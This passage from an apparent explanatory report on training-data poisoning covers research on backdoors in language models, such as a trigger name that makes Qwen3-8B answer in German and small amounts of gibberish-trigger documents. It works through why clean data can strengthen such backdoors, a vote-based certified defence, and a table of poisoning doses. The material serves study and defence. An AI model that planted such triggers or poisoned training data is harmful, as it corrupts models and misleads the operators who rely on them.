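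When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to zero when all of them were.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, and either could be linked to German. Training links German to the task because the task is more prominent, so the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, so only the name can account for it.

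Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits a weight to each feature and penalises large weights. On ordinary questions that contain the trigger, the model shows this fraction of the planted trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The penalty for linking the trait to the task has strength a, and the penalty for linking it to the trigger has a much larger strength, c.

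With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03 because q is 0. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is about 0.06 even after adding the matching clean examples, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment.

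The formula reproduces the shape of the results but was not fitted to predict them. It doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. It also leaves out a second effect of dilution. Once the model sees fewer than one poisoned example per training step, adding more clean data weakens the backdoor again.

Answering in German has little to do with sentiment, and this version of the experiment works only if the model that wrote the poison and the model trained on it start out the same. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without that condition. They trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4, all with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When the patch appeared on digits that had never been poisoned in training, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added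 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

A sentiment scorer's training data would provide plenty of such contrast, because most posts have the same format and no trigger. An operator who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch and finds nothing wrong could still get a backdoor after mixing the batch with the rest of the data. Testing the batch together with ordinary posts would be safer.

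Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it weakened the poison, and in Souly and colleagues' tests it made little difference. The same contamination rate can lead to any of these three outcomes.

### Guarantees from separate models

Experiments show only that particular attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed. Another approach is to build a model whose tolerance can be proved. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Levine and Feizi that does this by dividing the training data.

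A fixed rule assigns each training post to one of, say, 100 parts based on its text. The operator trains one model on each part, and the 100 models vote on every new post. A poisoned post lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, whatever its wording or label.

Suppose 80 models label a post negative and 20 label it positive. If 29 of the 80 switch to positive, the vote is 51 to 49 and the post is still labeled negative. A thirtieth switch produces a tie. The label therefore withstands any attack that adds 29 or fewer poisoned examples, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. In general, the result of a vote of A to B doesn't change if fewer than (A − B)/2 models switch.

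The guarantee is strict but covers few poisoned examples. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models is safe against only 49, one fewer than Wallace and colleagues used. The operator can raise the limit by splitting the data into more parts, but each model then learns from less data. Khan and Misri's model was 86.9% accurate when trained on all the messages and 74.3% accurate when trained on a twentieth of them, although a vote would recover some of the loss. With 100 parts, each model would get about 41,600 posts from a collection the size of Wagner and Metzler's, but only a few from a collection about one small company.

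The guarantee also applies to one post at a time, and posts with close votes have little protection. If 10% of a day's posts have a lead too small to survive 29 changes, the attacker might change all of their labels. An index equal to the share of positive posts minus the share of negative posts could then move by up to 0.20, enough to turn +0.10 into −0.10.

The proof assumes that the models share no contaminated component. If all 100 start from the same poisoned version of BERT, one backdoor could change every vote. Voting also doesn't keep false posts out of the index when the trained models label their sentiment correctly.

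### Doses and failures compared

The table lists the main results along with a few from earlier in the text. The doses can't be ranked because failure is defined differently in each row and the percentages are of different totals.

| Setting | Attack or error | Dose | Effect | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 genuine posts at +0.10 (worked example) | False posts scored −1 | 100 posts, 9.1% of the new total | Index falls to zero | The index is no longer positive |
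| Brand with 800 positive and 200 negative posts (worked example) | Flipped labels on that brand only | 301 labels, 0.3% of the dataset | Majority becomes negative | The brand's majority label changes |
| BERT, film reviews, two labels (Zhu and colleagues) | Random flips | 40% of training labels | Accuracy falls from 94.0% to 85.9% | Lower accuracy on clean reviews |
| BERT, Hausa news, five labels (Zhu and colleagues) | Errors of labelling rules | About 50% of training labels | Accuracy falls from 83.6% to 47.0% | Lower accuracy on clean headlines |
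| Laya, customer messages (Khan and Misri) | Labels swapped for a confusable option | 20% of training labels | Accuracy falls by 7.4 points | Lower accuracy on clean messages |
| Linear classifier, film reviews (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Examples designed to do the most damage | 750 added, 3% of the original set | Error rate rises from 12% to 23% | More errors on clean reviews |
| RoBERTa, film sentences (Wallace and colleagues) | Mislabelled sentences naming one film | 50 added, 0.07% of the training data | All 100 negative test sentences labelled positive | A negative sentence about that film gets a positive label |
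| Language models, 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | Documents with a trigger and gibberish | 250 documents, 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger at every size | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Qwen3-8B (Clarke and colleagues) | Number lists from a model told to use German | 5,000 examples, 4.8% of the mixture | German in 72.0% of answers, compared with 0% without clean data | An answer in German when the trigger name appears |
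| Single trading agent, Apple shares (Sua and colleagues) | Posts that are always negative | 15% of the posts it reads | Monthly return falls by 5.2 points | A lower return than without the posts |
| 100 models voting 80 to 20 (worked example) | Any poisoned training examples | Up to 29 examples | No change, guaranteed | The majority label changes |
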